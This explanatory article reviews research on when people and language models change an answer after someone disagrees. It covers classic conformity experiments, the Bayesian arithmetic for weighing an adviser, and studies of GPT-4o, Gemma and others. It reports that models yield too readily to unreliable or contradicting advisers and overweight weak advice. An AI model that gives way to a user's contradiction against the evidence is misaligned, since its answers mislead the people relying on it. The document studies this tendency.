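# How language models' deference to users and other models varies with their own and others' reliability

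## The two predictions and the human experiments behind them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text to produce more text. Users often dispute their answers. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, and the user replies that it is Sydney, the model should keep its answer. But suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened in a small town, and the model's answer is little better than a guess. If she replies that she has the town's records in front of her and the year was 1931, the model should probably give way. The two cases differ in how likely the model and the user each were to be right.

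Experiments can test whether language models yield according to those two quantities. Social psychologists asked the same question about people in the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Deference means giving up or weakening one's own answer because another party gave a different one. Conformity means movement towards the answer of a group or another party, whatever the cause. An experimenter can observe the movement but has to infer its cause, and the inference can be wrong. For example, if a model would have changed its answer just from being asked the question twice, the change isn't deference.

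In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, complained that most researchers had been using "group influence" as a loose name for several different things. The two psychologists split it in two. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", where positive expectations are those whose fulfilment brings good feeling and solidarity and whose disappointment brings alienation. The other party may be a person, a group or even oneself, since people also hold expectations about their own conduct. (The word "normative" has nothing to do here with what is rational or right.)

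The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. People may say something they don't believe because their friends expect it. They may also accept an opponent's claim as good evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent. Deutsch and Gerard illustrated informational influence alone with the example of a person who judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument they have always found infallible gives the opposite result. The person may well change their mind because they trust the instrument, which has no expectations for them to meet.

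### Hypotheses V and VI

Most of the 1955 paper concerns normative influence, and its first four hypotheses deal with group membership, anonymity and commitment to one's own earlier judgement. The two predictions are its last two hypotheses, which concern uncertainty. Hypothesis V is that the less certain people are of being right, the more susceptible they are to "both normative and informational social influences". Hypothesis VI is that the less certain people are that the others are right, the less susceptible they are to informational influence.

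Doubt about one's own judgement should increase both informational and normative influence, whereas doubt about the others should reduce only informational influence. Someone who thinks his colleagues are mistaken can still go along with them at a meeting. This complicates any test of Hypothesis VI, because people who yield as readily to a poor source as to a good one may be ignoring the quality of the source, or they may be noticing it and conforming for social reasons. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to remove the social reasons or hold them constant. It is also an open question whether anything in language models' behaviour should be called normative influence.

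Deutsch and Gerard had no data on Hypothesis VI, as they acknowledged in a footnote. They included it to qualify Hypothesis V and to counter an assumption they found in the work of the psychologists Leon Festinger and Solomon Asch. Festinger had written that people depend on what others believe when they cannot check a belief against physical reality. Asch had written that group influence grows as the situation to be judged becomes less clear. Both accounts imply that a harder task should by itself produce more conformity.

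The footnote's objection is that a task can be hard for everybody. If a person sees that the others are struggling just as he is, he has no reason to trust their judgement more than his own. He may still be influenced, because someone who trusts a stranger's estimate exactly as much as his own should move halfway towards it. But the difficulty of the question alone is no reason to abandon his own estimate for the stranger's. Deutsch and Gerard allowed an exception when several people agree. Three uncertain judges who agree can be better evidence than one uncertain judge, so agreement may restore the informational influence that difficulty took away. They did not add that the three must have judged separately, since their agreement adds nothing if two of them simply repeated what the first one said.

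According to the footnote, normative influence may also play a part on hard tasks. At any fixed level of trust in the others, a person who loses confidence in his own judgement is less committed to it, and so resists the others' expectations less. A rise in conformity on hard questions could therefore come from either informational or normative influence, which is a problem for the experiment Deutsch and Gerard then ran.

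### The 1955 experiment

They built it on Asch's line-matching task. Several people sit together and match a line to one of three others, and the differences are so plain that someone judging alone almost never errs. All but one of them are confederates of the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates announce the same wrong line, one after another, before the real subject gives his answer aloud. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 subjects erred on 36.8% of those rounds. They also cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%, and they found a rate of 33% in their own replication in Bern. So the basic effect is solid, although most answers in most of these studies were correct.

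The error rate does not show why people erred, because a wrong answer counts the same whatever the reason for it. When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, those who had yielded gave different explanations. Some had concluded that they must be misreading the lines and the majority must be right. Others had known the correct answer throughout but did not want to stand out. In the terms introduced in 1955, the first group reported informational influence and the second normative influence.

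Deutsch and Gerard recruited 101 students from psychology courses at New York University and varied the situation to strengthen or weaken each influence. To manipulate uncertainty, they had each student go through the 18 rounds twice. In one series, the lines stayed in view while everyone answered. In the other, the experimenter removed the lines about three seconds before the first confederate spoke, so everyone had to answer from memory.

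The social setting varied between students. Some sat face to face with three confederates who were strangers to them. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. They believed that bulbs on a panel showed three fellow students' answers, but an accomplice controlled the bulbs. Some of the students behind partitions also heard that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that every member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of theatre tickets. In a further variation, students wrote down their own judgement before they learned the others', either on an unsigned sheet that they threw away after the series, on a signed sheet that went to the experimenter, or on an erasable pad that they wiped clean after every round.

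The score was the number of errors in the same direction as the confederates', out of a possible 12 in each series. The averages are below, with the rise from one series to the other calculated from the published figures.

| Setting | Lines in view | Lines from memory | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, nothing written | 3.00 | 4.08 | 1.08 |
| Anonymous, nothing written | 2.77 | 3.15 | 0.38 |
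| Anonymous, group reward, nothing written | 5.60 | 6.87 | 1.27 |
| Anonymous, erasable pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 0.64 |
| Face to face, unsigned sheet | 0.92 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| Anonymous, unsigned sheet | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Face to face, signed sheet | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Anonymous, signed sheet | 0.92 | 0.46 | −0.46 |

The group reward had the largest effect in the table. Over both series, students in rewarded groups averaged 12.47 errors in the 24 critical rounds, about half, while students in the same anonymous setting without the reward averaged 5.92, about a quarter. Yet the reward was for accuracy and every error counted against the group, so a student who cared only about the tickets should have been more careful to rely on his own eyes. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted the result as normative influence. In the questionnaire afterwards, 7 of the 15 students in rewarded groups mentioned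 an obligation to the others without being prompted, and none of the students outside those groups did.

Their evidence for informational influence is less direct. Anonymous students with no reward still averaged 5.92 errors, while Asch's control subjects, who judged alone, averaged well under one. Deutsch and Gerard argue that if nobody can identify you and you belong to no group, any remaining influence must come from treating the others' answers as evidence. But they conceded that some students had not realised the others could not identify their answers, as the questionnaires showed, so part of the remaining influence may be normative.

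For Hypothesis V they compared the two series across 99 students, who averaged 2.20 errors with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. The difference was statistically reliable (p = .005) because each student was compared with himself, but it was only 0.40 of an error in 12 rounds, or about three percentage points. It was small largely because students who had written down an answer first made very few errors in either series. Among the 41 who wrote nothing, the table implies an average increase of about 0.9 errors.

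Taking the lines away was also a rather mild manipulation of certainty. When asked which series had left them more certain, 51 students chose the one with the lines in view, 2 chose the one done from memory, and 39 (about two in five) reported no difference. These answers add up to 92, although the paper gives the number of questionnaires as 90.

A footnote in the paper raises a more serious problem. Removing the lines made the task harder for the student, but he could see that the others were answering from memory too. By the reasoning behind Hypothesis VI, he should also have trusted them less, so it is not obvious that informational influence would rise. The extra errors may have occurred because the confederates agreed unanimously, which is the footnote's exception, or because the students' weaker commitment to their own judgement left them more open to normative influence. The table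 somewhat favours the second explanation, because among students who wrote nothing the rise was largest in the face-to-face and group-reward settings, where social pressure was strongest. But the difference between the face-to-face and anonymous rises was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint. The experiment supports Hypothesis V as Deutsch and Gerard worded it, for both kinds of influence combined, but it does not establish that uncertainty made anyone treat the others as better evidence.

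Students made fewer errors when they had first written down their own answer. Face to face, total errors fell from 7.08 without a written answer to 1.67 with an unsigned sheet and 2.52 with a signed one. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to normative influence working in the opposite direction, from a person's expectation that he will stand by what he wrote. Writing on an erasable pad helped less, reducing anonymous errors from 5.92 to 3.90. A chatbot's first answer normally remains in the conversation when it is contradicted, so tests on models tend to resemble the conditions with a written answer, whatever explains the effect.

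The order of the series also mattered. Students who began with the memory series made 5.71 errors in all, on average, against 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard supposed that giving in once, when it is easy, makes giving in again more likely. An experimenter who asks several questions in one sitting may therefore be measuring the effect of earlier questions as well as the current one.

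### Later experiments on people

F. J. DiVesta published an experiment in 1959 on how confidence and motivation affect susceptibility to informational influence. In a better-known study, *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) tested whether people conform less when being right matters to them, and found that it depends on how hard the task is.

According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016), each participant sat with two confederates, saw a photograph of one person, and then had to pick that person, perhaps in different clothes, out of a line-up of four. On 26 critical trials, both confederates answered first and gave the same wrong answer. The easy version showed the photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten; the hard version showed them for half a second and one second. Some participants believed that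 the task measured their ability as eyewitnesses and that the most accurate would receive $20, while the rest heard that it was only a pilot study.

The prospect of money cut conformity on the easy version by about half, to 15% of critical trials according to Franzen and Mader. On the hard version it raised conformity from 35% to 51%. The usual interpretation is that people who can see the answer conform mainly to avoid awkwardness, and stop when they have a reason to be accurate. People who can't see the answer but want to be right are thought to rely on the others for information. Participants with little at stake conformed on about a third of trials in both versions, so uncertainty alone hardly affected them. These figures support the first prediction for people who are trying to be accurate, but leave it doubtful for people who are not.

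Franzen and Mader count 90 participants across the study's four cells, about 22 in each, and suspect that the small sample may explain why payment had opposite effects. Other results on incentives do not settle the matter. In one of two experiments Franzen and Mader cite, 391 people answered trivia questions online with the most popular answer displayed, and payment for correct answers increased agreement with the majority. In the other, a version of the line task, conformity disappeared under individual rewards, though only ten subjects were in that condition. In their own line task, payment reduced errors from 33% to 25%. If payment made people follow the crowd on trivia and their own eyes on lines, that would be consistent with Baron and colleagues' results, but none of these later studies directly repeated the 1996 design.

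Baron and colleagues' experiment also shares a limit with the 1955 experiment. The confederates had apparently seen the same brief flash as the participant, so a hard trial gave the participant reason to doubt them too. Testing the second prediction requires changing how reliable the other party seems while keeping the participant's own evidence the same. Gabbert and colleagues did something like this in 2007 with eyewitnesses, who adopted more of another witness's account when they believed that witness had watched the event for longer.

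Two recent studies vary both the participant's reliability and the other person's. Hofmans and van den Bos (2025), in *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, asked people to estimate what percentage of the mushrooms in a forest were blue. Participants first inspected five nearby fields, with either 5 or 45 mushrooms in each, and gave an estimate. They then saw the estimate of someone who had sampled different fields, with that person's self-rated confidence (low, medium or high), and could revise their own. People moved further towards the other person's estimate when they had seen fewer mushrooms and when the other person was more confident.

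These results fit both predictions about as cleanly as any in the human literature. The experimenters controlled the amount of evidence, so less certain participants were also less accurate on average, and the other person had their own evidence. Someone who weights each source by its reliability would also produce this pattern. However, Hofmans and van den Bos excluded 15 people from the first experiment for ignoring the other estimate on more than 70% of trials, so the analysis covers only people who take advice at least some of the time.

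Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, put numbers on how the two kinds of confidence combine. In one experiment 203 Americans estimated how many animals they had seen in a picture, and in another 213 predicted state results in the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave an estimate and a confidence rating, saw a peer's estimate and confidence rating, and then answered again. The measure was

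s = (second estimate − first estimate) / (peer's estimate − first estimate),

so that somebody who starts at 60 animals, sees a peer's 80 and revises to 70 has s = 0.5. Staying put gives 0 and copying the peer gives 1.

On average, s was 0.37 for animals and 0.30 for elections. Most people gave their own first estimate more weight than the peer's, although neither was known to be more accurate and averaging the two would usually have worked better. A highly confident peer raised s more among participants with low confidence (by 0.12 in the animal task and 0.08 in the election task) than among those with high confidence (by 0.05 in both tasks). Even when the participant had low confidence and the peer had high confidence, s averaged only 0.50 for animals and 0.37 for elections.

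Both studies bear on the second prediction only indirectly. Hypothesis VI concerns doubt about whether the others are correct, but participants saw how confident the others claimed to be. Gradassi and colleagues gave no information about the peers' accuracy, and they warn that someone who merely projects confidence can gain influence over the people who are least sure. A test that showed participants the other party's actual accuracy would distinguish sensible weighting of others' answers from a tendency to be swayed by confidence.

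### Measuring how uncertain a language model is

To adapt these experiments to language models, researchers need a proxy for the model's uncertainty. Asking harder questions is the obvious counterpart to taking the lines away or showing 5 mushrooms in place of 45. But difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a model, and most researchers want a numerical measure of the model's uncertainty on each question. The first prediction concerns this uncertainty, while the rational benchmark, which weights every source by its accuracy, concerns how often the model is right. A model's confidence matches its accuracy only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Three measures of uncertainty are common.

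A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each step it computes a probability for every token it could produce next. If the question is multiple choice, a researcher can read off the probability of "B" and treat it as the model's confidence in B. This is precise and takes little compute, but these token probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a piece of text, not how likely it considers a claim to be true. When the answer is free text, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability, so a low figure for either may reflect only that the same answer can be worded in many ways. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning has usually settled the final letter by the time the model reaches it, so the letter's probability is close to 1 whether the reasoning was good or bad. Companies that sell access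 to their models also do not always disclose token probabilities.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Any model can supply it, and it applies to an answer as a whole, however worded. But the number is itself generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the answer. A model may write "90" because people who answer such questions tend to write numbers like that. If the researcher asks after the contradiction, the contradiction may already have changed the number, so it has to be treated as a result and not as a predictor. If the researcher asks beforehand and leaves the reply in the conversation, the model has already stated its confidence when it is challenged, much like having Deutsch and Gerard's students write down their judgement first.

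The third measure is the spread of repeated answers. The researcher puts the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and counts how often each answer appears. Answer entropy condenses the counts into one number,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of samples that gave answer i. Ten identical answers out of ten give an entropy of 0, a split of eight to two gives 0.72, and an even split between two answers gives 1. The method needs no access to the inside of the model and copes with written reasoning. It costs many runs per question, free-text answers first need sorting by meaning, and the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. More fundamentally, consistency is not accuracy. A model that has picked up a popular mistake may repeat it every time and score a perfect zero.

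Spread has another drawback, especially for testing the first prediction. If a model's answers split evenly between A and B, and it answers afresh when asked again, it will change its answer about half the time even if nobody contradicts it. A study that finds more switching on high-entropy questions might therefore be measuring this instability rather than deference. To correct for this, researchers can add a control condition that repeats the question without an opposing answer, then subtract the changes that occur there. Asch's subjects who judged alone served that purpose for the line task. The comparison can be tighter with a model than with students, because researchers can run the same model on the same question from the same starting point, with and without the contradiction.

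## Experiments that tell the model how accurate each source is

The most direct way to change how reliable an adviser seems is to state how often the adviser is right. An experimenter can put the figure at 55% in one prompt and 70% in the next, and change nothing else. The stated accuracies also let the experimenter calculate how much the model should defer and compare that with how much it does. Deutsch and Gerard could show that students conformed more in one condition than in another, but they could not work out how much a sensible student should have conformed.

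### The rational benchmark

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the outset. A model answers A and has probability c of being right. An adviser who is right with probability r answers B, so one of them must be wrong. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is c(1 − r), and the chance of the reverse is r(1 − c). By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the odds in favour of B are the ratio of the two:

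odds of B = r(1 − c) / [c(1 − r)].

The sums are easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log-odds of B = ln[r/(1 − r)] − ln[c/(1 − c)].

A source that is right half the time has log-odds of 0. The log-odds are 0.41 at 60% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, and 1.39 at 80%. Each further independent source adds its log-odds to the total if it supports B and subtracts them if it supports A. With a single adviser, the total is positive whenever the adviser's reliability, r, is higher than that of the model's own answer, c, so the model should switch in that case.

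Suppose a model is 60% sure of A, and an adviser with 80% accuracy says B. Subtracting the model's log-odds of 0.41 from the adviser's 1.39 leaves 0.98 in favour of B, or a probability of 73%. The model should switch to B, though without great confidence. If the adviser is only 60% accurate, the two cancel and the answers are equally likely. If three independent advisers with 60% accuracy all say B, their log-odds add up to 1.22 against the model's 0.41, and B has a probability of 69%.

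This reasoning leads to both of Deutsch and Gerard's predictions. A lower c makes B more probable whatever the adviser's accuracy, so a less certain model should defer more. A lower r makes B less probable, and an adviser who is right half the time should have no influence. If the adviser does worse than chance, the model should move away from the advice. The benchmark covers only informational influence, since it has no term for what the adviser wants to hear.

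It also quantifies the objection in Deutsch and Gerard's footnote that a task can be hard for everybody. If the model's accuracy and the adviser's both fall from 70% to 55%, their answers are still equally likely to be right when they disagree.

Agreement among advisers is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose the three advisers judge separately half the time and all repeat a single judgement the other half. Each is still right 60% of the time, but their agreement now raises the probability of B only to 54%. If they always repeat one judgement, the probability is back at 50%. When the model shares errors with a single adviser, it should still switch exactly when the adviser is more accurate, but it can be more confident in switching. For example, if the model and the 80% adviser are both right on 55% of questions, rather than the 48% that independence implies, the adviser's answer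 has an 83% chance of being right when they disagree.

### Information cascades

Several of the experiments borrow a design from economics. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Eventually it becomes rational to follow the others and ignore one's own evidence. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) gives an example with two urns. Urn A holds two white balls and one black, and Urn B holds two black and one white. An experimenter picks one urn at random. Three people take turns to draw a ball from it, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. Each ball therefore has a two-thirds chance of pointing to the correct urn.

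John says A, then Jim says A, and then Jack draws a black ball. Jack can infer that John drew white, and that Jim did too, if he assumes that Jim would have gone with his own ball in a tie. That makes two signals for A and one for B, which gives A log-odds of 0.69 and a probability of 67%. Jack should therefore say A despite his own ball. Everyone after him should also say A whatever they draw, so their answers add no evidence. Five people might all name Urn A even though they had drawn three black balls and only two white ones. Counting votes in such a group overestimates the evidence because, as *Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* points out, only the first speaker has heard nobody else.

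People in these experiments mostly decide as Bayes' rule predicts, but they give their private signal, the ball they drew, more weight than the rule does. Schöbel and colleagues measured this with a model that gives other people's decisions a weight β and the private signal a weight 2 − β, so that β = 1 matches Bayes' rule. Their participants' β was below 1, in line with a meta-analysis they cite.

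Leng and Yuan applied the design to language models in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2023). They concluded from GPT-4's explanations of its choices that conformity in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was informational. Zhong and colleagues object in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) that a model that mentions "Bayesian reasoning" may only be repeating the way scientific texts explain such choices. They set out to infer the influence from the decisions themselves, using nine models instead of one.

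### Nine models and their advisers

The nine models, all released in 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Mistral Small 3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. In the medical task, each model played a clinician on a panel and had to decide between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The prompt described the two diseases as equally likely beforehand and gave one symptom, such as vomiting, that pointed to the right disease with 66.7% probability. The model then saw the diagnoses of one to three equally experienced clinicians, human or AI, each 66.7% accurate. It reasoned step by step, chose a disease and gave its confidence on a scale from 50 to 100.

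The other two tasks had the same structure. In the legal task, the model predicted acquittal or conviction, and every source was 55% accurate. In the investment task, it classified a start-up as suited to venture capital or to conservative investment, and every source was 70% accurate. Each model completed the 52 trials in each task three times.

All nine models responded to the strength of the evidence. When the evidence was weakest, they chose the better-supported option in 94% of medical and legal trials and 85% of investment trials. With stronger evidence, they almost always did. Their average confidence also rose with the evidence. In the medical task, for example, it rose from 66% to 86%, where the correct probabilities were 67% and 89%. The models performed well, but the prompt stated every probability and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so they could treat the task as a textbook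 exercise in Bayes' rule. A model that passes such an exercise may still yield unreasonably to a user who contradicts it in conversation.

To find out how much each source counted, Zhong and colleagues fitted a regression in each task:

log-odds of the first option = β₀ + β₁ × private signal + β₂ × human advisers + β₃ × AI advisers + a constant for each model + error.

A rational model would give each source a weight of 1, so a smaller weight means the source had too little influence and a larger one means it had too much. Zhong and colleagues also looked separately at ties, the trials in which the private signal and the advisers cancelled out. A rational model has no preference in a tie, so it should follow the private signal about half the time.

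| Task | Accuracy of every source | Weight of private signal | Weight of human advisers | Weight of AI advisers | Private signal followed in ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 61% |

Models gave human and AI advisers statistically indistinguishable weights in every task. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found a marked preference for human experts, but its experiments varied who held a belief. When a prompt says that humans and AIs are equally accurate, a model has less reason to infer accuracy from the "human" or "AI" label.

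### Does uncertainty make models follow the crowd?

Zhong and colleagues think the legal task results reflect a different kind of influence on the models. They argue that at low or moderate uncertainty, models process information cautiously and underweight all of it. At high uncertainty, the models also show "a normative-like amplification", which makes them overweight what others say.

The weight of 1.55 has a small effect because an adviser with 55% accuracy has log-odds of only 0.20. Multiplying by 1.55 gives 0.31, the log-odds of an adviser with 58% accuracy, so the models treated these human advisers as if they were right about 58% of the time. By the same conversion, they treated the medical advisers, who were 67% accurate, as about 61% accurate, and the investment advisers, who were 70% accurate, as about 65% accurate. These converted accuracies are calculated from the published weights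 and do not appear in the paper. More reliable advisers still had more influence, as the second prediction requires, but a 70% adviser moved the models only about twice as far as a 55% adviser, while the benchmark requires about four times as far.

This conversion works only if Zhong and colleagues entered each source in the regression as its log-odds. They do not say they did, but otherwise a weight of 1 would not be the benchmark, and they adapted the model from Schöbel and colleagues, who used log-odds. The published confidence figures partly support this reading. When the private signal and two advisers agree, the weights imply a confidence of 69% in the legal task and 87% in the investment task, and the models' reported averages at that strength of evidence were 68% and 87%. In the medical task, the weights imply 79%, but the reported average was 86%. The medical figures fit much better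 if each signal entered the regression as 1 rather than 0.69. In that case, the models treated the medical advisers as about 66% accurate, which is almost exactly right, and there is little support for the claim that they underweighted advisers in that task. Under either reading, the models overrated the weakest advisers and underrated the strongest.

This arithmetic can't explain why the models gave the advisers more weight than the private signal in the legal task. Both were 55% accurate, yet the advisers had nearly twice the weight, and in ties the models sided with them 60% of the time. The advisers' weight relative to the private signal fell steadily from the task with the least accurate sources to the task with the most accurate. By the benchmark, it should have stayed the same, because two equally accurate sources deserve equal weight, whatever their accuracy. This pattern looks much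 like the conformity on harder tasks that Deutsch and Gerard, in a footnote, attributed partly to normative influence.

But each accuracy appeared in only one scenario, so the effect of the number cannot be separated from the effect of the story. In the legal task, the private signal was either a lack of direct evidence or the presence of circumstantial evidence. A model may have learned from its training text that one such fact is weak evidence about a verdict and that experienced lawyers know more. It may therefore have relied on the lawyers regardless of the percentages in the prompt. Running every scenario at every accuracy would separate the two effects.

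The word "normative" is also hard to justify in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, because none of the manipulations changed what the advisers expected of the model or whether they would learn its answer. Zhong and colleagues allow that the models might be reproducing patterns of human group behaviour with no social motive, and they think their finding that human and AI advisers had equal weight supports this.

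Zhong and colleagues say that the changing weights appear to be universal among the nine models they tested, because their regression found no variation between models. However, the regression gave all nine the same weights and let them differ only in a constant preference for one option over the other, so it could not have detected that some models follow the crowd and others don't. The paper also leaves unclear how much a third adviser should count. A private signal and three independent advisers would bring the probability in the medical task to 94%, but the highest figure in the paper is 89%, which corresponds to three signals. Perhaps Zhong and colleagues assumed that a third adviser who agrees with the first two is just following them, as in a cascade. If so, a model that treated all three as independent would appear to overweight advice.

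### An adviser against the model's own answer

In the cascade task, the private signal is a fact in the prompt, not an answer the model gave. The case that matters to users is when the model has already given its own answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests this case by setting a source's stated accuracy against the model's earlier answer.

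Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small model that Google releases for anyone to run. Gemma had to choose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers adjusted the wrong option so that Gemma would get about three quarters of the questions right. They measured its confidence from its token probabilities, which they rescaled so that confidence roughly matched accuracy. In a second prompt, they introduced another language model, "trained on exactly the same dataset", with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They explained in the prompt that 70% accuracy meant a 70% chance that the other model's answer was correct, and that 50% was chance. The other model did not exist, and the researchers set its answer to be the same as Gemma's, the opposite, or blank.

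An adviser trained on the same data as Gemma would probably find the same cities difficult. Without the explanation in the prompt, Gemma might therefore have had good reason to distrust the adviser on the questions where Gemma itself was unsure.

The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. In half the conditions the answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Researchers can't hide a person's first answer this way, because people remember what they said. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

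When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma switched 85% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Some of the switching in the hidden condition is instability, since Gemma changed its answer in about 12% of cases with no advice and no visible first answer, judging from the published averages. Advice accounts for the rest. Whether or not the first answer was visible, Gemma switched more often when the prompt gave the adviser a higher accuracy, and across all conditions it switched less often when its initial confidence was high, both in the predicted direction.

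However, the amount of switching was far from rational. Kumaran and colleagues looked for the level of initial confidence at which Gemma, with its first answer hidden, switched half the time. According to the benchmark, that level should equal the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which Gemma should switch half the time | Confidence at which it did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
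| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the top row was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and Gemma was told this in the prompt. Gemma still adopted the adviser's answer more than half the time unless it was at least 77% sure of its own. It also switched to a 70% adviser's answer on most questions where it had been 90% sure, when it should have kept its own answer and become slightly less confident.

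Kumaran and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole range of accuracies by calculating what an ideal observer would believe, given Gemma's initial confidence and the stated accuracy. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice left Gemma's confidence in that answer an average of 30 percentage points below the ideal observer's. Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as far after supporting advice.

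From this they infer that language models are especially sensitive to contradiction, but Gemma's first answer was hidden, so it could not see that the advice contradicted it. The two ratios may also differ partly because confidence cannot go above 100%. Suppose a model is 85% sure of an answer and gives every adviser who is 80% accurate double the proper weight in log-odds, whether the adviser agrees or disagrees. Its confidence falls 2.2 times as far as it should when the adviser disagrees, but rises only 1.3 times as far as it should when the adviser agrees. A model that trusts all advisers too much would therefore look much more sensitive to opposition than to support. The published ratios are further apart than in this example, so some real asymmetry may remain, but less than the ratios suggest.

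*Steering the Herd* (2025) reports a related asymmetry in a social-learning experiment. Its language-model agents underreacted to private signals that agreed with their existing beliefs and overreacted to signals that contradicted them. As a result, they needed a stronger public consensus than Bayesian agents before they ignored their own evidence and joined a cascade. Overreacting made these agents less deferential because the contrary evidence was their own. Excessive switching after a contradiction therefore need not come from giving special weight to other people's opinions.

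### The effect of seeing one's own answer

Gemma was more confident in its first answer when it could see that answer, even without advice. Its confidence without advice was then 21 percentage points too high, although seeing its own answer gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, the error without advice was practically zero. Kumaran and colleagues call the increase a choice-supportive bias.

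Copying earlier text does not by itself explain why Gemma kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible. In an easy task about even numbers, it changed the answer 9% of the time when its real answer was visible, but 75% of the time when the researchers replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. Nor did the bias come from favoring text in the prompt over knowledge stored in the model, since it was about as large with fictitious cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33%) or hidden (31%).

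Writing an answer down had a similar effect on Deutsch and Gerard's students. For Gemma, the experiments show that it matters whose answer it is, but not why.

When the first answer is visible, as it normally is in a chat, the two errors nearly cancel. After the researchers subtracted the effect of seeing the answer, opposing advice still moved Gemma about twice as far as it should have. But Gemma started out too confident, and it ended up only 9 points too confident on average. Someone who measured only the final answers might conclude that the model weighs advice quite sensibly.

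Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o behaved similarly. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers could not compare it with the ideal observer because its token probabilities were unavailable. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

### Discounting one's own answer

A model can yield too much because it gives the adviser too much weight or because it gives its own answer too little. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the second of these. They recorded how probable a model found various answers to an arithmetic problem, then showed it one of those answers as a suggestion from a user or a calculator, and looked at how much of the original preference survived. In simplified form, their equation is

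final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the suggestion.

A rational model has w = 1, since new evidence is no reason to discount the old. In nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. With w = 0.4, a model that is 90% sure of its answer acts as if it were 71% sure, so it gives way to an adviser that is 80% accurate when it should have overruled it. Kawada and Kellis did not tell the models any accuracies in this experiment, so it cannot show whether the effect of the suggestion was the right size.

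Underweighting its own answer cannot fully explain Gemma's behaviour in the latitude task. An adviser no more accurate than a coin toss gives a model no reason to switch answers, however little the model trusts its own. Gemma must also have given the adviser some credit just for giving an answer. Its three thresholds are close to those of a model that counts its own log-odds at a little under half their value and adds about 0.5 to any adviser's log-odds, whatever the stated accuracy. This is only a rough description, since it fits two adjustable numbers to three data points, but it suggests that stated accuracy affects a model's deference without fully determining it.

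Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models discount repeated evidence. A second, distinct message supporting the same answer moved the models less than the first had. This is a mistake if the sources are independent, because each should add its full log-odds. The models largely discounted an exact repeat of the first message, which is correct. They also gave later messages more weight than earlier ones. Most experiments present the advice last, so some apparent deference to advisers may be a preference for the most recent message.

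### Changing only the stated accuracy

Two experiments from autumn 2026 avoid the main weakness of the cascade study by holding the questions and the suggested answers fixed while they change the stated accuracy. Both use multiple-choice questions, for which the benchmark needs a small adjustment. If a question has k options and a mistaken adviser is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones, the advice favours the suggested answer over each alternative by

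ln[r/(1 − r)] + ln(k − 1).

With four options, an adviser who is right 25% of the time provides no information. One who is right 40% of the time is wrong more often than right, but their advice still doubles the odds of the suggested answer against each of the others.

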